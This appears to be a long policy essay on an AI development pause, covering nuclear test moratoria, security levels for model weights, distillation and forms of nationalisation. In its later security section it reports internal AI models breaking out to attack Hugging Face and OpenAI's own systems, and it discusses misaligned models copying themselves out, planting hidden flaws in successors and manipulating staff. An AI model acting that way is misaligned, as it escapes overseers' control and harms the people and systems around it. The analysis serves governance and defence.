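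Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the Americans kept testing. He also offered far more openness than Khrushchev had. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put monitoring stations around each country's main test site. By late summer American scientists were operating seismometers at three places around the Soviet site, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The permanent instruments planned for the following year would be able to detect an explosion there of only a few tons.

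Gorbachev's example persuaded many members of Congress, but not President Reagan, who could have joined him in halting tests. In August the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, the first time it had adopted a binding moratorium. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure in the autumn, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland.

By December 1986 the Soviet leadership wanted to end its unilateral halt to nuclear testing. In a secret memo, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), seven senior officials counted 23 American tests since the halt began. They judged the halt a political success but warned that continuing it "might cause harm to our security". To keep the goodwill they had won, they proposed waiting until the first American test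 of 1987 and then testing about as often as before the halt. That month the government announced that it would resume testing and blamed Reagan's refusal to stop, as NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume* reported.

The Americans tested in early February. Western diplomats thought Soviet scientists would need only a week to get ready (NZPA-Reuter, *Soviet N-test ‘ready in week’*). The Soviet Union ended its halt on 26 February, after almost 19 months. Before resuming tests, it ordered the American scientists to switch off their monitors (NZPA-AP, *Soviets to resume N-testing*). A Soviet general, Gely Batenin, said the moratorium had not weakened the country relative to the United States, but admitted that it had come close to upsetting the balance (The Christian Science Monitor, *End to Soviet test ban*). He had reason to justify the new tests, so the moratorium may have done less damage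 than he implied.

By September the Soviets had carried out 16 tests since ending their moratorium. That month the two governments agreed to open full negotiations by 1 December on ending tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. The moratorium may have helped bring about this agreement, but it did not produce a ban.

### Why some halts led to treaties

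| Halt | Could a rival detect cheating? | Military value of what the state gave up | How easily could it restart? | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes in the atmosphere, less surely underground | High | Within weeks or months | None before testing resumed |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Moderate, since underground tests could continue | Fairly easily | Within eight weeks |
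| Biological weapons, 1969 | Hardly at all | Low, in the government's view | Slowly, once it had destroyed its stocks | 1972, but the Soviet Union broke it |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Yes, for all but very small tests | High | Within about a week | None, though talks followed |

Being able to detect cheating did not ensure that a rival would join a halt. Gorbachev's was the easiest of the underground test halts to monitor, but Reagan refused to join because he wanted to test. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the verification talks of the 1980s, argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring to protect the testing programme. But a treaty without monitoring could be worth little, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

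The value of the activity seems to have mattered more. In the two halts that led directly to treaties, governments gave up something they could do without or replace, while in the other two they gave up tests that their armed forces badly wanted. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but they are discouraging for an AI pause, which would stop work just as it was becoming most valuable. The nearest AI equivalent to the 1963 treaty would be a ban on releasing new models, which would be easy to check but would let the most dangerous research continue.

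Whether a state was ahead or behind also affected its choice. The Americans joined a moratorium in 1958, when their scientists thought they were ahead, and refused one in 1985, when their president said they were behind. According to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles passed on a theory that the Soviets had lost interest in a ban when they learned at the Geneva talks how far behind they were. The theory suited Washington, and the Soviets then observed the moratorium for almost three years. Still, China is behind in AI, and a freeze that kept it behind would have limited appeal unless it feared the technology itself or expected the gap to widen.

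Because testing was easy to restart, it was easier to stop, but the promise to stop was also less convincing. The 1961 resumption of testing was still damaging trust 24 years later, when Reagan's officials cited it against Gorbachev. A failed AI pause could likewise make the next one harder to arrange. But failure did not rule out later success. Another test moratorium began in the early 1990s, after the Cold War, and in 1996 the five main nuclear powers signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although the United States and China have not ratified it.

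### Where AI differs

Eisenhower could stop American nuclear tests by announcing it, because his government owned the weapons and paid for the laboratories. The laboratories' directors lobbied hard against the halt but could not test a bomb without his approval. Private companies own most frontier AI, and the US government has no clear legal power to stop them from training it. A private workforce might make a pause harder to violate secretly, since more than a thousand AI employees signed a public statement in July. But the Soviet Union hid the real size of its biological weapons programme for well over a decade, even though the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

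Nuclear tests also earned no money, so a government that stopped them saved the expense and lost no customers to its rival. A pause in AI would cost companies revenue and investors part of their investment. It would also give a rival a commercial reason to continue, because its companies could win customers from those that had stopped.

Because AI progresses so quickly, a country that halted alone for a long time would lose much more ground than the Soviet Union did when it stopped nuclear testing. Gorbachev's halt lasted almost 19 months, and his own general said the country still had rough parity at the end. Both superpowers already had enough weapons to destroy each other, so falling behind in new designs mattered less than it might have. If the American lead in AI is about six months, a complete stop as long as Gorbachev's would leave the United States about a year behind, or further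 if automated research sped up progress elsewhere.

Unlike a nuclear test, training a model also produces no shock wave that seismologists in another country could detect, and a developer can pass off capabilities research as safety work. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, where the same laboratory could develop a vaccine or a weapon and the treaty allowed defensive research. Any pause shared by the United States and China would need inspectors who could tell capabilities research from safety work.

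## Securing the national AI effort against theft and sabotage

When Eisenhower stopped nuclear testing, existing American bombs stayed under military guard. But a country that pauses AI development leaves its best models on the computers of private companies, which also sell access to them over the internet. If a rival's spy copied one of those models, the pause would give the rival time to use it.

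### What a rival could steal or damage

The most valuable target is a model's weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out that they combine everything that goes into a model, including compute, data and the researchers' methods. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but anyone with a copy of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), with no restrictions or monitoring.

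The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. A frontier model fills terabytes, and a developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold it. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 58 days to copy five terabytes, and the defenders might notice in that time. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would hinder legitimate work.

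Research methods are much smaller than model weights and harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. Experts consulted for the study worried most about human sources, such as an employee who takes a bribe or talks too freely at a conference. Methods are worth stealing because better ones halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike a stolen model, which is useful at once but goes out of date, a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

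A saboteur wants to slow the leader down or spoil its work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to do this, including break-ins at data centres, tampering with hardware before it arrives, and poisoning training data so that a model misbehaves later. Setting the leader back by three months narrows the follower's gap as much as stealing three months of progress would.

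### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each one. Each level adds to the measures of the level below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one attack | Kinds of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software updates, two-step logins, records of who has access |
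| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, monitoring of staff, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
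| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | No connection to outside networks, supervision of everyone with access, highly trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Insiders have far less money than a criminal gang, but they are in the third class because they already have access. RAND counted 38 ways to get at model weights, and a developer has to defend against all of them at once, since excellent software security does not help against a bribed engineer.

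RAND offered the levels as a rough guide, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the top ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

A state can also attack repeatedly. The leading cyber powers can carry out attacks of the fourth class more than 100 times a year. If each attempt on a developer had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. A defence that usually works may therefore be too weak to protect a model for the length of a pause.

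### How the developers measure up

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met even SL3. Anthropic was aiming for roughly SL3. Its security standard for models at its third safety level, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It covers state hackers only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic accepted that it would need a higher standard to stop a state determined to steal its weights.

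Outsiders cannot easily tell how much has changed since, because a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. The best recent guide is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a field-wide agenda published in July. It estimates that AI companies can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active state support. If these estimates are right, a typical frontier developer was still short of SL3 in mid-2026, and none will be safe from a top-priority state operation before about 2031. Parrack also thinks developers are not on track to withstand an attack by a state, but cites as evidence RAND's assessment from two years earlier.

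Thiergart and colleagues, who belong to a task force that draws on security staff from the leading developers, hope to go faster. They want SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch it on within six months of deciding to. This is more a goal than a forecast, and it depends on companies starting now on slow jobs such as building secure sites and getting chip designs changed. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the models most worth stealing may exist before SL5 is available.

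The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there was no known, publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Security practice has also been careless at times. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, which would not meet RAND's second security level.

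### What theft does to a lead

Suppose America is four months ahead of China, and China would need two weeks to get a stolen American model running. If China stole the weights, America's lead in models would shrink to two weeks. A two-year lead would shrink to the same two weeks, so a country with poor security gains little by getting further ahead.

If America spent its four-month lead on a pause and China stole nothing, China would draw level just as the pause ended. If China stole the weights on the first day, it would draw level after two weeks and could be three and a half months ahead by the end. That assumes China could build on the stolen model as well as its developers could, which is doubtful if it did not steal their methods too. But even if China made no further progress, the pause would no longer prevent it from having the most capable model.

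Theft does more harm to a country that has paused than to one that is racing. A racing country soon has a newer model, which makes the stolen one less valuable, but during a pause the stolen copy stays as good as the best American model. A longer pause also gives thieves more time. If they had a 10% chance of success each month, they would have a 34% chance of stealing the weights during a four-month pause and 72% during a year-long one.

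America would still lead in compute after a theft of model weights. The lead would help its economy and defences, but would help less against loss of control, because a single careless operator with a dangerous model might cause a disaster.

### Copying a model by questioning it

A rival can reproduce much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. This produces an imitation rather than the exact, immediately usable copy a thief would get, and it requires chips, time and a reasonably good model to start from. Secure storage does not prevent distillation because the developer sells the model's answers. The developer can limit how much each customer asks, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it would go out of business if it stopped answering questions altogether.

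American developers say that Chinese companies are distilling their models on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Chinese developers create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round restrictions on American models and systematically collect the models' answers. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it also cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who said that Chinese developers use distillation to avoid investing in their own data. The researcher's account is better evidence than a competitor's complaint, but it does not show how much of China's progress comes from distillation rather than its own research.

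Anthropic thinks America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and closed the gaps in its chip controls. It does not say how much each measure would contribute. The two measures are connected, because a distiller with fewer chips can train less on the answers it has collected.

*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that the security company Xint had found a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces (the working that a model produces before it answers) between models, which could also make it cheaper to distil a rival's model.

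The surest defence against distillation is to keep a new model off the market. A pause in releases therefore protects a developer's lead, but a pause in training does not if sales continue, because rivals can keep learning from a model that its developer has stopped improving. Distillation is unlikely to take a rival far beyond the model it copies, so it is more likely to help the rival catch up than pull ahead.

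The White House has published a memo on distillation, and a committee of the House of Representatives has unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal and to make it easier for American developers to warn one another about attacks. IFP, a think tank, also wants the Justice Department and the competition authorities to help companies resist distillation.

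### What only a government can provide

The government can provide some protection that no company can. Intelligence agencies can learn which foreign groups are preparing an attack, warn the target, and look for spies among its staff. Government hackers can test a developer's defences with methods that private testers lack. The government also has guarded sites. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the Energy Department's national laboratories, which already protect nuclear secrets.

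Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of private staff vetting, with interviews for people in the most sensitive jobs, but they doubt this would keep out agents of a leading state. Companies might need classified contracts or new legal powers to use the government's own checks.

The government also has a reason to pay for developers' security, because a developer bears the full cost of stronger security but gets only part of the benefit. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public, so the developer will buy less security than the country needs. Public money could make up the difference. A rule that holds every developer to the same standard could also do this, because no company would then lose ground to a less careful competitor.

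Gekker and colleagues had experts from industry, government and civil society rank what the field should do next. The experts ranked a national deterrence strategy as most important, meaning a policy on how America would respond if another state stole or sabotaged its AI systems. No government office is responsible for writing one. Such a strategy has to deter attacks before they happen, because sanctions cannot get a copied file back.

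Better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second, and hardware that protects models while they run ranked fourth. In a separate ranking by value for money, more modest projects did best, led by a shared library of security tools and a standard for teams that test defences by attacking them. Three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing to AI developers, so the standard's high ranking deserves some caution. That interest does not explain the first choice in the main ranking, since only a government can threaten sanctions.

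A more practical proposal, from IFP, is that the defence department and intelligence agencies agree guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. This would show how much the highest levels of security cost before anyone made them compulsory.

### The price in speed, openness and staff

The first two levels impose little burden because they consist mostly of good practice. The top level changes how people work every day. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights stay on an isolated network inside a single building, where only tested and approved software can run. Staff have to move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. Even people with the highest clearance enter the most sensitive areas in pairs.

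Protecting methods could be even more disruptive, because researchers carry them in their heads and discuss them with each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top security levels to separate teams into compartments and limit researchers' travel and communication. Fewer people would then know enough about a model to notice a mistake in another team's work. Some researchers would probably leave for a more open employer, and government vetting could exclude foreign researchers.

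A country in a race may decide that strict security slows it down too much. Suppose that security measures slow its research by 20% and that the two countries would otherwise move at the same speed. The leader then loses 2.4 months of its lead every year. In the earlier example, a theft shortened the lead by three and a half months, so the measures protect more of the lead than they use up only if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than about 69 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which may be the better reason for guarding it.

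A government that has already decided to slow down can adopt strict security without losing any more of its lead. If it wants research to run 20% below full speed, the delays caused by security can make up part or all of that slowdown. The security also protects the lead that allows the government to slow down.

### The AI inside the walls

Keeping foreign agents out of an AI project does not make its models safe. Background checks on every employee would not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI with models that its staff were testing. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they got access to hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

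Some measures help against both theft and misaligned models. For example, limiting how fast data can leave a building slows down both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues regard a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and expect defences against states to protect against much of what it could do, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it. The experts behind the July agenda thought studying how an AI might attack the computers it runs on would be among the best uses of money.

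A government could reach SL5 and still lose control of the models it was guarding, because isolation restricts what a model can reach without changing what it tries to do. A misaligned model that helps with research could put hidden flaws into its successor, and staff might then release the successor believing it was safe.

### Caution or a more confident race

Supporters of stronger security argue that it gives developers time to be cautious. The model of Armstrong and colleagues offers some support for this, since a leader with a small lead chooses a level of safety in proportion to it. If a theft cuts the lead to an eighth, from four months to two weeks, a safety level of 40% falls to 5%. Anthropic's paper similarly warns that in a close race, companies would rush out new models and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

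But a secure lead only makes caution possible. A government could also use that security to race with less fear of being copied, and the American record in 2026 suggests that it might. Bessent described the lead as something the country must not lose, which suggests that he did not intend to use it to slow down. Anthropic's paper also calls for a larger lead and faster adoption of AI in democracies, though by November the company was delaying its own next model.

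Security can also hide failures. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that the public learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. If the same models had tried to escape from a sealed government site, they might have done no harm outside it. But officials could have kept the attempt secret, as the Soviet authorities hid the cause of the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk.

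A government can keep weights and methods secret without hiding everything else. It could clear outside evaluators to work inside the secure area and give them a legal right to report dangerous behaviour. Gekker and colleagues recommend channels for sharing incidents, which would also help developers learn from one another's failures, though the public might still hear little. Because some reports would reveal a method or a weakness that an attacker could use, officials would have a plausible excuse for withholding embarrassing ones too.

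Both claims are partly right. A pause needs security, but better security does not make a government slow down, and a government will have less reason to promise restraint once it believes its lead is safe. Legislators who want the time gained through security to be used for caution should therefore attach conditions on pacing and outside scrutiny when they approve security funding.

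## Nationalisation and its partial forms

Frontier developers need some protection that only a state can supply, and a government that guards a developer's buildings and vets its staff will probably want a say in what the developer builds. How much say it gets depends on the form of control. A government that only buys AI models can buy from another developer, while one that owns the developer can stop a training run. The table shows who would decide under each form in the United States.

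| Form | Who decides on training and release | Who can order a pause | Main legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and security conditions | The company | The company; the government can only stop buying | Procurement law and security clearances |
| Licences and compulsory orders | The company, within limits set by officials | A regulator, if Congress gives it that power | Export law, the Defense Production Act or a new licensing law |
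| State shareholding | The company's directors | The directors, unless the government's shares carry a veto | A negotiated deal, or a new law for a compulsory stake |
| Merged public–private project | Joint managers, with officials having the last word | The project's managers or the president | Contracts, the Defense Production Act and probably a new law |
| Full ownership | The government | The government | An act of Congress, with compensation for the owners |

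### Contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a large customer, the government can ask for guarded servers, vetted staff or a special version of a model, and a company that refuses loses the business. Anthropic accepted many such terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

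That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude could fight reliably without human control, and it thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

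On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

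In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, telling the company "we are very close here". The Justice Department had described the ban in much milder terms than Hegseth. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

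Anthropic then lost a parallel case in Washington, where it was challenging a designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges split two to one. The majority considered it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

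The Pentagon has a reasonable case for choosing another supplier. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that commanders face uncertainty when a company they depend on reserves control over lawful military uses. But Anthropic's restrictions existed only in a contract, and the company could not enforce them through the software or see how the military was using Claude. A model might still refuse an order because of its training, which is a good reason to test it or buy a different one. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so, which makes the wider ban look more like punishment than caution.

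Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, yet the government gained no control over the company's training or releases. Procurement can therefore hurt a developer badly without slowing AI development. The government was also using its power as a customer to remove limits on AI, which suggests that more state control might not bring more caution.

### Licences and compulsory orders

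A licence gives officials more control, because a company needs their permission before it acts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, will not license a commercial reactor until the operator has an emergency plan. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would design a training run and a regulator would decide whether it could start. Such a system would require an act of Congress, as would Amodei's proposal to let the government block training.

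Without a new law, officials have to adapt old ones, as they did in June when they used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models. The most powerful of these laws is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. The Biden administration also used it in an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

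Congress wrote the act to get things made, so it suits a race better than a pause. But the president can also use it to allocate scarce supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could claim so much compute for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, even though private companies would keep their buildings and staff. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether the president could do this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

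Another part of the act, Section 708, might help companies pause together. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that keep to them a defence against antitrust claims. The president would have to find that slowing down served national defence, which Trump is very unlikely to do. A later president could try it without waiting for Congress, though rivals of the companies involved would probably sue.

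### Buying shares

Shareholders normally choose a company's directors and let them run it. A 5% stake would give the government little formal influence. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needs shareholder approval, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

A golden share gives its holder special powers over a company, even if the stake is small. In June 2025, Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in exchange for a golden share that gives the president extensive control over the company's operations, according to the Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam Shareholder*. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over training runs. But Trump could demand the U.S. Steel share because a foreign buyer needed his approval, and he doesn't have that leverage over an American developer that is not for sale.

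The US government now owns shares in many companies it considers strategic. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* gave an early count of $10 billion committed, most of it to the chipmaker Intel. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) put the total at about $27 billion by July 2026. These shares did not always bring more control. The government got its Intel stake by giving up its rights to reclaim an earlier grant and to share in the profits from it. The private companies in which it holds shares have no securities filings for the public to read.

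In the summer of 2026 politicians of both parties began to discuss public ownership of part of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. On 5 June Trump told reporters that making the public partners in the AI revolution "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a portion of their profits. In July Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

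David Sacks, who was still advising the White House, had publicly warned against such stakes. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) attributes his opposition to his libertarian views and his worry about what Democrats might do with the shares once in power. By October, progressives were already planning how to use the government's existing stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election, according to Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026).

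Adam Thierer objects to every form of state ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets show which ideas work, while a government that co-owns AI companies would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. If the aim is to share AI's wealth or limit its risks, he prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is persuasive against a large stake with special powers but much weaker against a 5% non-voting stake, which would work much like a tax.

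Thierer worries mainly that state ownership would hold back innovation. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might welcome that, but shareholdings also give the government a financial reason to oppose a pause. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and a year's pause would cut its value by a fifth. A government with a 5% stake would lose $10 billion, and one with Sanders's 50% would lose $100 billion. Officials might still order the pause, but they would have to explain the loss to voters who had been promised a share of the profits.

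### One project, merged or owned

In a merged project, the leading developers would pool their researchers and compute under government direction, while private investors might keep their shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted something like this in *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build AGI, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He forecast that the companies would join more or less voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture, and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

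The US government would need a law to take full ownership of AI companies. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners for what it takes, which would be very expensive for companies of this size. Google's AI work would be especially hard to nationalise because it is closely tied to the rest of its business.

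For these reasons, many people who study state control expect the government to add one power after another and to take full ownership only as a last resort. The events of 2026 fit this expectation. Washington used procurement, export law and voluntary testing, and discussed taking shares in companies, but did not try to merge them. A crisis could change that quickly. In September 2008, under a law Congress had passed less than six weeks earlier, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, replaced their chief executives and acquired the right to buy nearly 80% of their shares.

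### What one project could improve

A single project would end the race between American companies, and only foreign projects could then overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much this could improve safety. In the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Suppose the best American company leads the next one by 0.1 and the best Chinese one by 0.3, and that enmity is 0.5 throughout. While the American companies compete, the leader chooses a safety level of 20%. If they merge, the relevant lead becomes the 0.3 over the Chinese company, and the safety level rises to 60%.

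The merged project would also have far more compute than any one company. If America has nine times China's compute, and each country pools all of it and devotes the same share to research, the American project could keep its lead with only a ninth of its research chips and use the rest for safety research. If it instead used all its research chips to go faster, it would move about three times as fast as the Chinese project, by the square-root rule that fits Parrack's estimates.

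Stopping development would also be simpler, because competition law would no longer be an obstacle. An inspector would watch one set of data centres instead of several, and a single order could halt all frontier training in the country.

Security might also improve, since guards and intelligence officers could concentrate on fewer sites. This advantage is less certain, because a single successful spy could steal all the best American methods if they were in one place. The government could also help several companies reach a high level of security without merging them.

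Aschenbrenner also makes a democratic argument. He would rather trust superintelligence to a chain of command that leads to an elected president than to the head of a private company. Voters can remove a president but not Altman or Amodei. But secrecy can make this accountability largely theoretical. When Truman, then a senator, asked what the Manhattan Project was spending its money on, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman learned the details only after he became president, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

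### What one project could make worse

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined these arguments for Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. If several companies have similar models, none can easily dominate the others or the government, whereas whoever instructed the best model in a single project would have no domestic rival with a comparable one.

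This danger differs from ordinary abuse of power because AI could replace the people whose cooperation a government needs. A president who wanted to use the army against political opponents today would have to persuade thousands of soldiers and officials, and some would refuse, whereas AI systems trained to obey might not. A project could reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve important instructions and by keeping records its leaders could not erase. These rules would work only if someone outside the project could enforce them.

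A merger would remove the independence that Anthropic relied on in its dispute with the Pentagon. As a separate company, it could refuse the military's terms and take the government to court when officials punished it. The public learned a great deal from the case, including how thin the Pentagon's justification was. Managers of a state project who objected to mass surveillance could resign or complain internally, but they would be working for the government they were objecting to.

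Separate companies also notice one another's mistakes. They test different safety methods, so if one method fails, another company may have a better one. They have commercial reasons to point out a rival's failures, and researchers who lose confidence in one employer can move to another without leaving the field. If a single national project adopted a method with a hidden flaw, every frontier model in the country might have that flaw.

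A state project might struggle to keep its best researchers. Federal pay is far below what AI companies offer, so the government would probably have to employ them through contractors, as it does at its nuclear weapons laboratories. Higher pay would not keep those who object to military work. Those who left could join developers abroad, though strict controls on chips would limit how many of these developers could make use of their skills.

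A merger would also look threatening to China, and a strong Chinese reaction could eliminate the safety benefits. In the earlier example, merging raised the safety level from 20% to 60%. If the merger doubled China's enmity to 1, the level would fall to 30%. If China also pooled its own developers and halved the American lead, the level would fall to 15%, below the original 20%.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a more ambitious plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In their US National Project scenario, the US government races to build superintelligence and then uses its advantage to control AI development everywhere. The project would have to stay ahead, keep its secrets, avoid a war with frightened rivals, quickly learn to control superintelligence, and then use its power well. Barnett and Scher prefer to prepare for an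 international halt. Their case is convincing against a project that races to superintelligence, but a government could also merge its country's AI developers to slow them down.

### Designing a project that can stop

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a state project safer, without taking a position on whether one is a good idea. The design relies on getting bad news to the top quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability from a list agreed in advance. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, so managers would have some warning.

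Urgent reports would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send the president news of imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with their managers about a risk could appeal to a panel outside their chain of command, and a representative would speak for them so they could remain anonymous.

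Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line halt it by pulling a cord. In the AI project, a worried researcher would contact one designated person, who would carry out the halt. That person would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher would justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within about an hour. If they found the threat credible, a senior official and the project's board would hear of it within a few more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume.

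Some halts would be false alarms, or even sabotage by a spy, but short ones would delay the project little. If each of 500 researchers mistakenly stopped a run once every five years, the project would have 100 unnecessary halts a year. At an hour each, they would take up just over 1% of its time. The president could also order a halt. The order would go through the same designated person, because computers with no connection to outside networks cannot have a remote off switch.

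Planned checkpoints would matter more than emergency halts. The project would need the board's approval before training a model, before moving from the first stage of training to later ones, before using the model for research, and before giving it access to any more systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. On a board of seven with a two-thirds rule, three doubtful members could stop the project.

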